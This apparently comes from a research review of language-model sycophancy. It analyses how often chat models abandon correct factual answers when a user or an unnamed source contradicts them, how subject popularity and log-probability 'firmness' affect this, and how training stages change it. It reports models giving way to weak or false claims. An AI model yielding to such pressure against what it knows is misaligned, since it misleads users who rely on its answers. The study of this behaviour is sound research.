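Dividing the questions into thirds discards the differences within each third, so Jeripity Venkata also fitted a logistic regression for each model:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b ln(page views)

Here p is the probability of switching, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The fits used generalized estimating equations, which allow for related observations, such as several replies to the same question. The slope b was between −0.38 and −0.50 in the five models.

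With a slope of −0.39, each additional unit of ln(page views) multiplies the odds of switching by e^(−0.39), or about 0.68. A tenfold increase in page views adds 2.303 units, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.39 × 2.303), or about 0.41. The resulting change in percentage points depends on the starting rate. For a model that switches 95% of the time, the tenfold increase lowers the odds from 19:1 to 7.7:1 and the rate to 89%, a drop of 6 points. For a model that switches 64% of the time, it lowers the rate to 42%, a drop of 22 points.

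Gemini's slope is the steepest of the five, at −0.50, although its switch rates hardly differ between tiers. At that slope, ten times as many page views should lower a switch rate of 96% to about 88%. Jeripity Venkata attributes the discrepancy to the greater statistical power of a continuous measure, but greater power makes a slope easier to detect, not steeper. Gemini did not switch on only about 18 of the 450 questions, so a handful of famous subjects could determine its slope. The effect also disappears when hedged replies form a third category, and Jeripity Venkata treats it as only suggestive.

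A further regression combined the models and tested popularity together with the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry. The coefficient was −0.92 for popularity (95% interval −1.13 to −0.70) and 0.02 for edits (−0.27 to 0.31). Unlike in DYNAMICQA, edits had no detectable effect, but the interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. The two measures were almost exactly uncorrelated (−0.002), which casts some doubt on the edit counts, because one would expect people to edit the entries of famous subjects more often.

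The popularity coefficient of −0.92 is about twice as large as those for the individual models, most likely because this regression used base-ten logarithms. Dividing −0.92 by 2.303 gives −0.40 per natural-log unit, in line with the other results. The switch rates support this explanation. Claude's odds of switching fell from about 20 to 1 in the least popular third of subjects to 2.5 to 1 in the most popular third. If the slope were −0.92 per natural-log unit, that fall would mean a typical subject in the most popular third had only about ten times the page views of one in the least popular third. In base ten, it would mean nearly 200 times as many, which is far more plausible in a sample whose page views range from 27 to 492,490.

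None of these regressions controls for the type of question or for how plausible the false answer was. Some false answers were absurd. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived around 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, a film director who died in 1963, as a director of *Breaking Bad*, a series that began in 2008. A model could reject both from the dates alone, without remembering the right answer. It is more likely to know the dates of a famous subject, so part of the effect of popularity may come from general knowledge about the subject rather than better memory of the disputed fact.

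Jeripity Venkata checked this for Llama by removing all 60 questions on which it had resisted the document alone. Llama's difference between tiers in the main test shrank but did not disappear. The check is demanding because Llama had answered most of the 60 correctly on its own, so removing them also removes many of the facts it recalled best.

### When the model has not yet answered

The difference in switch rates between famous and obscure subjects largely depends on the model having already answered. The next table gives the rates for the least and most popular thirds of subjects when the message contained only the document and when it also reported the model's earlier answer.

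| Model | Document alone: least popular | Document alone: most popular | Answer reported: least popular | Answer reported: most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Gemini | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek | 97.3% | 94.0% | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama | 94.7% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 52.7% |

GPT-5.5 accepted the false answer for nearly every famous subject when a message reported its earlier answer. The rate fell to 71.0% when that answer appeared in the conversation as its own reply. An experiment that used only reported answers would have suggested that popularity makes no difference to whether GPT-5.5 accepts a false answer.

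Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, isolated the effect of showing a model its earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy. When the advice contradicted Gemma's choice, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if its own answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible.

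Gemma did more than copy its earlier answer. In a separate task about which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's earlier answer with the wrong number. Gemma abandoned that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was its own. A visible answer therefore seems to prompt the model to draw on its stored knowledge. If so, seeing the answer would help more with popular facts, because the model has more stored knowledge about them.

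Llama doesn't fit this account. It switched 22.7 points less often for famous subjects even when the document came alone, so it draws on its memory even without a previous reply. Placing its answer in an earlier turn also made almost no difference compared with reporting it.

### Telling a model which source to use

The instruction had a larger effect than popularity. Jeripity Venkata showed the models the same false statements for 100 questions, spread about equally across the three tiers. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer in every reply that named one of the two candidates. When told to use their own knowledge, they gave it in 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek) of such replies.

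These percentages leave out the many replies that named neither candidate. Claude gave the false answer to 4 of the 34 least popular questions, 1 of the 33 in the middle and none of the 33 most popular, for a total of 5. Its published overall rate is 7.6%, or 5 out of 66, so the other 34 replies must have named neither. The same calculation for each model gives the following counts out of 100.

| Model, told to use its own knowledge | False answer | Resisted | Neither |
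|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Jeripity Venkata writes that Claude gives its trained answer 92.4% of the time under this instruction. Over all 100 questions, the figure is 61%. For Gemini, the instruction removed nearly all the false answers, but about half of its replies then contained neither name. Gemini had answered only 46% of the full set of questions correctly without a document, so in many of these cases it may not have known the answer.

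Popularity still made a difference under the own-knowledge instruction. Llama gave the false answer to 19 of the 34 least popular questions and 9 of the 33 most popular, and DeepSeek to 26 and 13. The other three models each gave it to four of the least popular questions and at most one of the most popular, which is too few to measure an effect.

The instruction can also recover an answer a model has already given up. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested small open models on questions from PopQA and three other datasets. They kept only questions a model answered correctly in two wordings, and pressed it for up to four turns until it adopted a chosen false answer. In 126 such conversations, they then asked the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. It gave the right answer in 68 cases, repeated the false one in 20, and hedged or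 declined in 36.

In a later test with 46 conversations, Llama 3.2 3B recovered the right answer 16 times when it could see the whole exchange, and 42 times when Dutta and colleagues replaced the exchange with the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. The model's answer therefore depended on the rest of the conversation, and it could still produce the fact after conceding it. A high switch rate does not mean that the contradiction erased the fact.

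### Is a disagreeing source pressure or evidence?

The message saying that a new source disagrees applies no social pressure, but it is also weak evidence, because it doesn't name or quote the source or give any reason to trust it. The right response therefore depends on the model's own estimate of the source's reliability.

A careful reasoner would also give up obscure facts more readily than famous ones, so this difference can't settle which of the two the models were responding to. In the earlier example, a model gave Nolan a probability of 0.90 against 0.05 for the rival name. To make the two names equally probable, the source's statement would have to be 18 times as likely with the rival as director as with Nolan. For Trikonis, at 0.50 against 0.40, it would have to be only 1.25 times as likely. A moderately reliable source should therefore change the answer about Trikonis but not the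 one about Nolan.

Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice changed Gemma's confidence more than probability theory prescribes for advice of the stated accuracy. The change was about 2.6 times as large as it should have been when Gemma's answer was hidden, and twice as large when the answer was visible.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested directly whether it matters that a wrong claim comes from the user rather than another source. They gave four newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly, with an added sentence supporting a wrong option. The wrong option was the same in every version, but the sentence attributed it to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

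Credible sources swayed the models far more often than the user's own belief did, both before and after the model had answered. The user's belief swayed them somewhat more than an ordinary third party's. Sources described as 90% accurate also had more effect than those described as 50% or 20% accurate. Similarly, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models object less to false statements credited to a textbook than to those credited to a friend. An unnamed "new source" probably falls somewhere between the friend and the textbook, but nobody has measured where.

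Whether the user relays the source's claim matters less. When the user reported that a tool had returned the wrong answer, most models adopted that answer nearly as often as when the tool returned it directly. When a user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had a similar effect in both cases. If the models had been giving way to win the user's approval, hiding the answer from the user should have reduced the effect. However, the models were told in both cases that only factual correctness counted toward their score, which may have already weakened any tendency to please the user.

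Training probably makes the five chat models in the main experiment more influenced by sources. Li and colleagues calculated how much weight models give to a user's assertion relative to a document's, with values below 1 favoring the document. The average fell from 1.19 before the later stages of training to 0.85 after them for Llama models, and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Qwen3 models.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of a user's unsupported opinion on PopQA. After a correct answer, the simulated user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. After a wrong answer, the model received the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article, presented either as a reference note or as something the user thought. The table gives the results for the PopQA questions.

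| Model | Right answers given up to the user's opinion | Wrong answers corrected by the note | Wrong answers corrected when the user asserted the note's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 67.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 62.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.2% | 61.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1% | 59.2% | 46.1% |

Qwen3-8B accepted most of the corrections but hardly ever gave up a right answer when the user only stated an opinion. Llama 3.1 8B did both readily. A high switch rate after a message about a source therefore doesn't predict how a model will treat a user who only says that the director was David Nutter. The first two columns involve different questions, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of evidence. The last two columns use the same questions and content, and presenting the note as the user's opinion causes a loss of between half a point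 and 16 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results also call for caution, because its readiness to change an answer varies greatly with the task and the wording. It gave up 72% to 95% of its PopQA answers when an unnamed source contradicted them. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged its verdicts on short moral stories, rather than its factual answers, and compared each reply with the same conversation without the challenge. The model changed its verdict only 2.9 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but 15.2 points more often when the user expressed a hedged doubt without proposing a verdict.

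The main PopQA experiment has no control in which a model sees its own answer and the question again without a contradiction. Huang and Zhang found that models sometimes change a verdict even without one. The omission probably matters less for questions about directors, because a model asked twice would rarely name David Nutter unprompted. It could matter more for questions about genre or country, where only a few answers are common.

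Models' responses to pressure and to evidence may be hard to separate internally. In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to giving way to users. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, while their general abilities stayed largely intact. Frontier models that resisted users more also tended to resist credible sources more. On a mixture of questions that the models had first answered correctly and incorrectly, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

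This overlap makes the PopQA result relevant to user pressure, since a model that follows a vague source too readily is likely to follow a user too readily. But nobody has yet measured how often these five models switch answers in the same experiment when the message is "I think it was David Nutter", and both the switch rates and the effect of popularity could be different.

### Whether the first answer was right

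None of the regressions accounts for whether the first answer was correct, which is the largest gap in the analysis. Depending on the model, between 38% and 60% of the challenged answers were wrong. Wrong answers are more common for obscure subjects, so the least popular third contains more switches that are not flips.

If models also abandon wrong answers more easily, wrong answers alone could produce the effect of popularity, as they could have in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. Jeripity Venkata lists the correctness of the first answer among the variables that later analyses should include, but compares right and wrong first answers only in the condition where a single message reported the earlier answer. In that condition, Llama clearly abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, but the other four models did not. The three closed models had almost no room to show a difference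 there, so the comparison is weak evidence of how right and wrong answers fared in the main test.

A follow-up experiment suggests that page views don't capture something important about individual facts. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight model versions on the 100 most and 100 least popular questions in a PopQA sample. This time, the contradiction began "I found a source that says", and the models had to reason step by step and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before answering again.

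Among the obscure questions, the models' confidence ratings predicted which answers they gave up, but page views did not. The ratings were slightly higher where the model had originally been right, with a weak correlation of 0.134. The models rated their confidence after reading the contradiction and writing out their reasoning, so a low rating may partly reflect that the model had already decided to give up its answer. Page views also span a much narrower range in the obscure group than in the full sample, which makes any effect of popularity harder to detect.

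One obscure question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965. When the user cited a source that called Seki a politician, Claude recalled the comet but suggested there might be another Tsutomu Seki and accepted the new answer. When told to rely on its own knowledge, Claude recalled the same comet and rejected the claim. The question counts as obscure because few people look Seki up, but Claude had the relevant knowledge in both cases.

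## How firmly an answer is held, and when firmness stops protecting it

If repetition in the training text protects a fact, it should do so largely by making the model's answer firmer. Page views can't test this because they don't measure how strongly a model prefers its own answer to the one a user suggests. In 2026, several teams measured that preference from the model's probabilities, separating firmness from push. Firmness is how far the log-probability of the model's own answer exceeds that of the user's suggestion, and push is how much the user's pressure reduces that lead. Each additional unit of firmness multiplies the odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one by e, or about 2.7.

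Firmness protects an answer well when a false claim appears in the same prompt as the question. It gives much less protection when the user objects after the model has answered, and in some small models it gives almost none.

### Claims in the same prompt as the question

De Marez and colleagues measured both quantities in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They took their questions from PlausibleQA, which lists several plausible wrong answers to each question. Every prompt listed the right answer and one wrong answer as lettered options, and the team averaged over both orders to cancel out any preference for one letter. They kept only items that passed the two tests of knowledge described earlier.

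They then added 13 kinds of text to the prompt. Eight supported the wrong answer, and the table shows how many known answers those eight changed.

| Text added to the prompt | Known answers flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 55% |
| The user believes it and is very sure | 47% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| The user believes it, at two middle levels of certainty | 34% and 24% |
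| The user offers money for it | 33% |
| A majority endorses it | 21% |
| The user believes it but is very unsure | 17% |

The other five kinds of text gave social context, such as the user claiming to be a professor or promising a reward, but didn't endorse an answer. Each flipped fewer than 1% of answers, so a user's status alone has almost no effect.

These averages include many very small models, so they are a poor guide to how current chat models behave. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar test of four larger models, in which the prompt attributed a wrong option to an AI, an expert, a majority or a student. On questions the model had answered correctly without the claim, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong option 10% of the time, Claude 14%, Gemma 4 31B 25% and Qwen3-32B 28%. The expert had the most influence on all four. Across all questions, the rates were 21% for GPT-5.4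 and 47% for Qwen3-32B. The first set of rates still includes lucky guesses, because a single correct multiple-choice answer counted as knowledge.

De Marez and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning. On items that both versions answered correctly, tuning reduced the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. Firmness rose by a median of 10.75 units, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by more than 40,000. The same words also shifted the tuned models more, by a median of 2.67 units, but these models started with a much larger margin in favor of the right answer.

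That push is larger mostly because firmness varied 3.9 times as widely in tuned models as in base models. When the team divided each model's push by the spread of its firmness, they found no reliable difference between tuned and base models. Tuning therefore seems to help by making answers firmer rather than by making models discount what the user says. The comparison has 28,704 observations but only 87 distinct questions, so the result may not hold for other kinds of facts.

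A large average gain in firmness doesn't guarantee fewer flips, because flips depend on how many answers lie close to the threshold, not on how firmly the typical answer is held. When the user offered money, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had given up but gave up 301 that the base models had kept, so the flip rate barely changed.

Larger tuned models held right answers more firmly than smaller ones and flipped less often, even among answers of similar relative firmness. Larger base models were also firmer, but they flipped almost as often as smaller ones. Tuning made models more vulnerable in 6 of 23 matched pairs, and the models in five of those pairs had at most 4 billion parameters.

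A second study tested more directly whether firm answers resist pressure better, by sorting each model's answers by firmness. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five series of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main results use 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. An item counted as known if the model gave the right option the highest probability, a weaker test than the one De Marez and colleagues used. The team divided the known items into fifths by firmness. To apply pressure, they picked a wrong option at random and put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question.

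Within each model, firmness grew several-fold from the least firm fifth of answers to the firmest, while the push differed by at most a factor of two or three between fifths. Flip rates therefore fell steeply, and tuned models gave up 12% to 52% of all their known answers but only a few percent of the firmest fifth. The earlier comparison of Nolan and Trikonis assumed that the same words push equally hard on both answers, and these results suggest that this is roughly right for claims in a prompt. If frequent facts are firmer, they should flip less often in this format even if the push is the same.

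Later training could even create a difference that a base model does not show. Yao and colleagues found that later training multiplied the median lead of a model's answer over its second choice by between 2 and 20, depending on the model and the dataset. If it multiplied every lead by five, the Nolan answer's lead would rise from 2.89 to about 14.5, and the Trikonis answer's from 0.22 to 1.1. A push of 3.0 would then flip both answers before training but only the Trikonis answer afterward. Real training need not increase all leads by the same factor, and it can also increase the push.

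Part of the pressure on a model's answer comes from the mere mention of an alternative, regardless of whether the model trusts the user. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't claim that B is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B. A test of famous and obscure films would need a control that mentions David Nutter without calling him the director. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of seeing a name for deference.

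### Objections after the model has answered

Yao and colleagues then let each model answer and sent the pressure as the user's next message. They kept the same fifths, based on how firmly the model held its answer when the question stood alone. One message simply challenged the answer: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The tuned models abandoned more than half of their right answers in the least firm fifth, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. Even in the firmest fifth, the tuned models abandoned 6% to 52% of their right answers.

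Base models mostly kept their answers under the same challenge. They abandoned almost none of the firmest fifth of their answers and at most 20% of each other fifth, except for Qwen2.5's two least firm fifths. The comparison excludes the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter. The tendency to back down therefore seems to come from later training, although the stage varies. In the Tülu 3 series, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and weaker after training on preferences between replies. In OLMo-2, it grew at every stage.

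The other message named a wrong option: "I think the answer is B." Tuned models adopted that option for 61% to 100% of their known answers overall, and firmness often gave little protection:

| Model | Firmest fifth of known answers given up to a named alternative |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, all three tuned versions | all |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct | nearly all |
| Tülu 3, three versions | between a third and three quarters |
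| Llama 3.1 base | about half |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | about a quarter |
| Mistral base | none |

Qwen2.5 Instruct is the clearest exception among the tuned models. It gave up nearly all of its least firm answers, so the message did affect it, but it kept about three quarters of its firmest ones. Firmness can therefore still protect answers in a small tuned model. Qwen2.5 Instruct also resisted the user better on these items than its base version did.

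The results for OLMo-2 do not prove that firmness has no effect on these models. A rate near 100% at every level of firmness can also mean that the push exceeds even the largest lead, as probably happened with Qwen3-32B in the capitals experiment. The bare challenge, in which the user names no alternative, supports this reading, because the same tuned models gave up firm answers less often than weak ones. Llama 3.1 base is stronger evidence that firmness can fail to matter. It gave up about half of its answers at every level of firmness, so an effect in either direction would have been visible.

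Changing these firm answers in a chat format meant overcoming Mistral Instruct's median lead over its second choice of 14 to 16 units, or odds of more than a million to one. When the same sentence came before the question, it flipped only a few percent of the model's firmest answers, so something about the conversation, beyond the claim itself, must account for most of the effect. The model may treat the user's reply as a request for a different letter and remain just as likely to answer correctly in a new conversation. Similarly, Dutta and colleagues found that small models recovered facts they had conceded to a user.

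Results differ for larger models. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on questions about medicine, economics and business. They first asked each question with ten options, usually 100 times, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied. They then asked it again with four options. After the model answered, they added a wrong fifth option and told the model to choose between that and its own answer. The wording was neutral ("Consider this alternative option"), so the test named an alternative but applied little social pressure.

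The table shows how often four of the models switched, depending on whether their original answers had all agreed.

| Model | Economics: answers agreed | Economics: answers varied | Diagnosis: answers agreed | Diagnosis: answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5% | 21.9% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 77.2% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0% | 60.6% | 48.9% | 67.2% |
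| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6% | 12.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% |

In economics, most of these models switched less often when their answers were consistent, but consistency made much less difference in medical diagnosis, especially for GPT-5.4. Llama's 77.2% comes from only about 35 questions, since it rarely varied its answers in economics. Guo and colleagues counted every switch, whether or not the first answer was right, so part of the difference may come from models abandoning wrong answers. Even so, the results show that a model's certainty can still matter after it has answered.

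Which wrong option the user suggests also matters. Guo and colleagues found that a model was more likely to switch when the suggestion was the wrong option it had chosen most often. By definition, the model's preferred answer has a smaller lead over that option than over one it never chooses. It might therefore be easy to persuade a model to replace an obscure director with someone who made similar films, but hard to persuade it to name an Assyrian king instead.

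### Consistent answers that still change

Huang and Zhang measured how much of the total effect comes from weakly held answers in eleven frontier models. The main test of their method, SycoLens, uses 240 of the moral stories mentioned earlier, each with and without the user's pushback. It therefore measures changes in moral verdicts, not whether models give up known facts.

Each model gave a verdict on every story 21 times. A story counted as close to the model's boundary between the two verdicts if at least 4 of the 21 answers disagreed with the rest. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on these stories than on stories where all 21 answers agreed. For a hedged objection that named no alternative, the difference was about 37 points.

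On average, the opposing opinion changed Claude Sonnet 5's verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than the control did. This average obscures a large difference between ten stories near the model's decision boundary, where the effect was 92 points, and stories where its answers all agreed, where the effect was only 17.5 points.

However, far more stories had unanimous answers, 175 to 223 of the 240 for each model. In the three models that the opinion affected most, these stories accounted for 53% to 60% of the total effect. Guo and colleagues' data show something similar for facts and reasoning. GPT-5.4's original answers varied on only about 10% of the economics questions, and roughly 70% of its switches came from the other 90%. Excluding weakly held answers would therefore remove the cases most likely to change but could leave most of the changes.

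Unanimous answers are weaker evidence of certainty than they appear. A model that gives the other verdict 13% of the time will produce 21 identical answers in about one set out of 20, yet its firmness is only ln(0.87/0.13), or about 1.9. By the same calculation, firmness could be as low as about 3.5 after 100 identical answers, and about 2.8 after the 50 that Guo and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4. They call every switch after unanimous answers "pure sycophancy", but an ordinary push of 4.0 could flip an answer at any of these levels. Log-probabilities, where the developer makes them available, can distinguish such answers from those with a firmness of 15.

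A model's first answer can also be one it rarely gives. Huang and Zhang replayed some stories with the model's own minority verdict as its first answer. In nine of the ten models they compared, a fairly confident opinion from the user made the model return to its usual verdict more often, by 33 to 77 percentage points, and the content of that opinion made little difference. The same could happen with obscure facts. If a model usually names another director but answers Trikonis once, a bare "Are you sure?" may bring back its usual wrong answer. Counting this as a flip would treat a lucky answer as knowledge the model gave up under pressure.

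The kind of objection changes which models look vulnerable. The models ranked in similar orders under three opinions that named the opposite verdict, and also under three objections that named no verdict, but the average rank correlation between the two groups was −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points under the fairly confident opinion and 5 under the hedged objection, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22. The stories were the same, so a difference in how firmly the models held their answers cannot explain the change in order.

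Some recent models hardly changed their answers. Claude Opus 5 kept its verdict when given the opposing opinion, even near its boundary, and GPT-6 Astra changed 2 of its 24,000 original answers. If models resist equally well when users dispute facts, there will be almost no flips for popularity to predict.

Huang and Zhang also tested six models on arithmetic, where they could tell corrections from mistakes. When users objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and at least 85% of the replies that showed this work ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion. A model without a search tool can't check who directed *Supercock* by redoing a calculation. It can only try to recall the name again, so the firmness of its memory matters more.

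### What a rational reasoner would do

A careful reasoner would also give up obscure facts more readily than famous ones, as noted earlier, so a popularity gradient alone is not evidence of sycophancy. Bayes' rule, which prescribes how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief, shows how large a push an objection deserves. In logarithms, it is

new lead = old lead − ln [P(objection if the suggested answer is right) / P(objection if the model's answer is right)]

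If the model's probabilities are accurate, the old lead is how firmly the model holds its answer, and the last term is how much the objection should shift that lead. The size of the shift depends on how reliable the objector is, not on how firmly the model holds its answer.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a person picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If the person names a rival answer, the push toward it is ln[3r/(1 − r)]. If the person only says that the model is wrong, the push toward each rival is smaller, because the objection does not favor any one of them.

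| How often the person is right | Push from naming a rival | Push from objecting without naming one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.30 | 2.27 |
| 70% | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| 25% (guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | −0.25 |

In the film example, a person who is right 70% of the time and names David Nutter should overturn the Trikonis answer, which has a firmness of 0.22, but not the Nolan answer, which has a firmness of 2.89. A person who is right 90% of the time should overturn both. Naming a rival should also sway the model more than a bare objection, so part of its extra effect is justified.

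Other patterns are harder to defend. In the last row of the table, the person is wrong so often that naming an answer should make it less likely. Yao and colleagues included such a source, a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time", but neither this endorsement nor any other they tested lowered the endorsed option's probability in any model. Kumaran and colleagues used the same rule as a benchmark and found that models gave opposing advice much more weight than agreeing advice. A rational reasoner would weigh both equally if their stated accuracy were the same.

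A model can be sycophantic even when its probabilities agree with Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' stated probabilities with those the rule prescribes. Including the user's belief shifted the probabilities strongly, compared with including a third party's belief or none. This shift increased errors in models that already overreacted to evidence, but it could reduce errors in models that underreacted, because the sycophancy partly offset the underreaction.

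The benchmark also requires accurate probabilities, and the leads researchers read from models are often much too large. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma 3 12B's leads by 3.3 to make its confidence match its accuracy on questions about the latitudes of cities. After that correction, a lead of 10 units means odds of about 21 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. The tuned models that Yao and colleagues tested typically gave their MMLU answers a probability of at least 0.89 but answered only 57% to 71% of the questions correctly. A rational reasoner that knew it was overconfident would give up some answers that appear extremely firm.

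This correction doesn't justify the most compliant models' switches. If Mistral Instruct needed the same correction as Gemma, a lead of 14 units would mean odds of about 70 to 1. With four options, a user who says "I think the answer is B" would have to be right 96% of the time to justify a switch, and nothing in the conversation suggests the user is that reliable.

Yao and colleagues conclude that a model is complying, not reacting to evidence, when its response to pressure is unrelated to how firmly it holds an answer. This is probably right for these models, but the flat line is not the best argument for it, because very strong evidence should also overturn firm and weak answers alike. The better argument is that a user's "I think" is very weak evidence.

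### Why popularity can still matter in larger chat models

The flat lines seem to conflict with the popularity gradients of 21 to 31 points that Jeripity Venkata found in four of five larger chat models. Three differences between the experiments could explain this, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

The two studies used different formats. Yao and colleagues' smaller models first replied with only a letter, and could accept the user's claim by changing that letter. The chat models had to write a false name after their own earlier reply had named the person they thought was right. They also saw a statement from a "new source" instead of a user's opinion. The smaller models gave up more answers when the claim came after their reply than when it came before the question, while most of the chat models gave up fewer. When given only a document, most chat models already accepted its claim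 almost every time, so their rates had little room to rise.

The models in the flat-line results are also much smaller, but size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. Yao and colleagues repeated their measurements of firmness and push on models with up to 72 billion parameters, though only for claims in the prompt. Base models hardly became firmer with size, and the push did not shrink. More certain answers also held up better after the model had replied in both Llama 3.3 70B, which Guo and colleagues tested, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Training after pretraining may matter more than size.

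Finally, Yao and colleagues included only questions that a model answered correctly on its own, while the popularity test also included many that models first answered wrong. Any part of the gradient that comes from models abandoning wrong guesses would not appear in Yao and colleagues' results, even if they sorted their questions by popularity.

A simple calculation shows how large a difference in firmness the gradient would require if firmness were the only cause. Suppose the push varies from question to question according to a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a scale of s. The log-odds of a switch are then

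ln[p / (1 − p)] = (average push − firmness) / s

In the regressions by Jeripity Venkata, these log-odds fell by about 0.90 for a tenfold increase in page views. If s is 1, firmness would have to rise by 0.90 units to explain that fall. This is small compared with the leads of 10 units or more in tuned models, so firmness could plausibly explain the whole fall. But s is unknown, and a weaker push or a larger share of right first answers on famous facts would have the same effect.

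None of the studies that measured firmness or certainty also measured how often a fact appears in a pretraining corpus. Guo and colleagues suggest that poor coverage in the corpus causes some of the uncertainty, but they did not count documents. Some studies link frequency to recall and others link firmness to resistance to user pressure, but none tests both links on the same facts.

Yao and colleagues' results show which kind of pressure to use in the test on OLMo models suggested earlier. The tuned versions of OLMo-2 gave up every one of their firmest answers when the user named an alternative after the reply, so a test using that kind of pressure could not reveal any effect of frequency. A claim in the prompt, or a challenge after the reply that names no alternative, could still reveal a difference between frequent and rare facts.

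## Adjusting for popularity when estimating overridden knowledge

Experiments on user pressure usually report how often models switch answers, not how often they give up something they knew. Models know more about famous subjects and also keep more of their answers about them. Adjusting for popularity makes comparisons between models and question sets fairer, but it can't identify which switches overrode knowledge, because a subject's page views don't show whether a model knew a particular fact about it.

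### Switches that began with a correct answer

Jeripity Venkata reports separate switch rates for right and wrong first answers in one condition, where a single message restated the model's earlier answer and then gave a false one. Multiplying each rate by the number of first answers of that kind gives the share of switches in which the model gave up a correct answer.

The paper gives no such breakdown for the main test, where the model's answer appeared in an earlier turn, but the overall figures limit what it could be. Claude, for example, answered 48% of the questions wrongly and switched its answer on 85%. Even if it abandoned every wrong answer, it also abandoned right answers on 37% of the questions, which is 44% of its switches.

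| Model | Right answers given up (single message) | Wrong answers given up (single message) | Switches that began with a right answer (single message) | Possible range for that share in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% of 279 | 98.3% of 171 | 62% | 55–74% |
| Claude | 93.2% of 234 | 95.4% of 216 | 51% | 44–61% |
| Gemini | 96.2% of 208 | 97.9% of 242 | 46% | 44–48% |
| Llama | 56.6% of 221 | 83.0% of 229 | 40% | 30–68% |
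| DeepSeek | 77.5% of 178 | 82.0% of 272 | 38% | 0–74% |

Counting every switch in the single-message condition as overridden knowledge would therefore overstate it by a factor of 1.6 (GPT-5.5) to 2.6 (DeepSeek). For most of the models, the share of switches that were away from right answers is close to the model's accuracy, because a model that switches nearly every time gives up right and wrong answers alike. GPT-5.5 gave up 274 right answers and Llama only 125, partly because GPT-5.5 started with more right answers.

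These shares are upper limits, because some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. If a tenth of Llama's 221 right answers were guesses, and Llama gave those up as often as it gave up wrong answers (83%), then about 18 of its 125 switches away from right answers would not have overridden knowledge. The share of all its switches that overrode knowledge would fall from 40% to 34%.

Llama gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, which is common. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also reports consistently higher switch rates when the original answer was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning reduced switching more for right answers than for wrong ones, so the share of switches that override knowledge may be smaller in models that reason before they reply.

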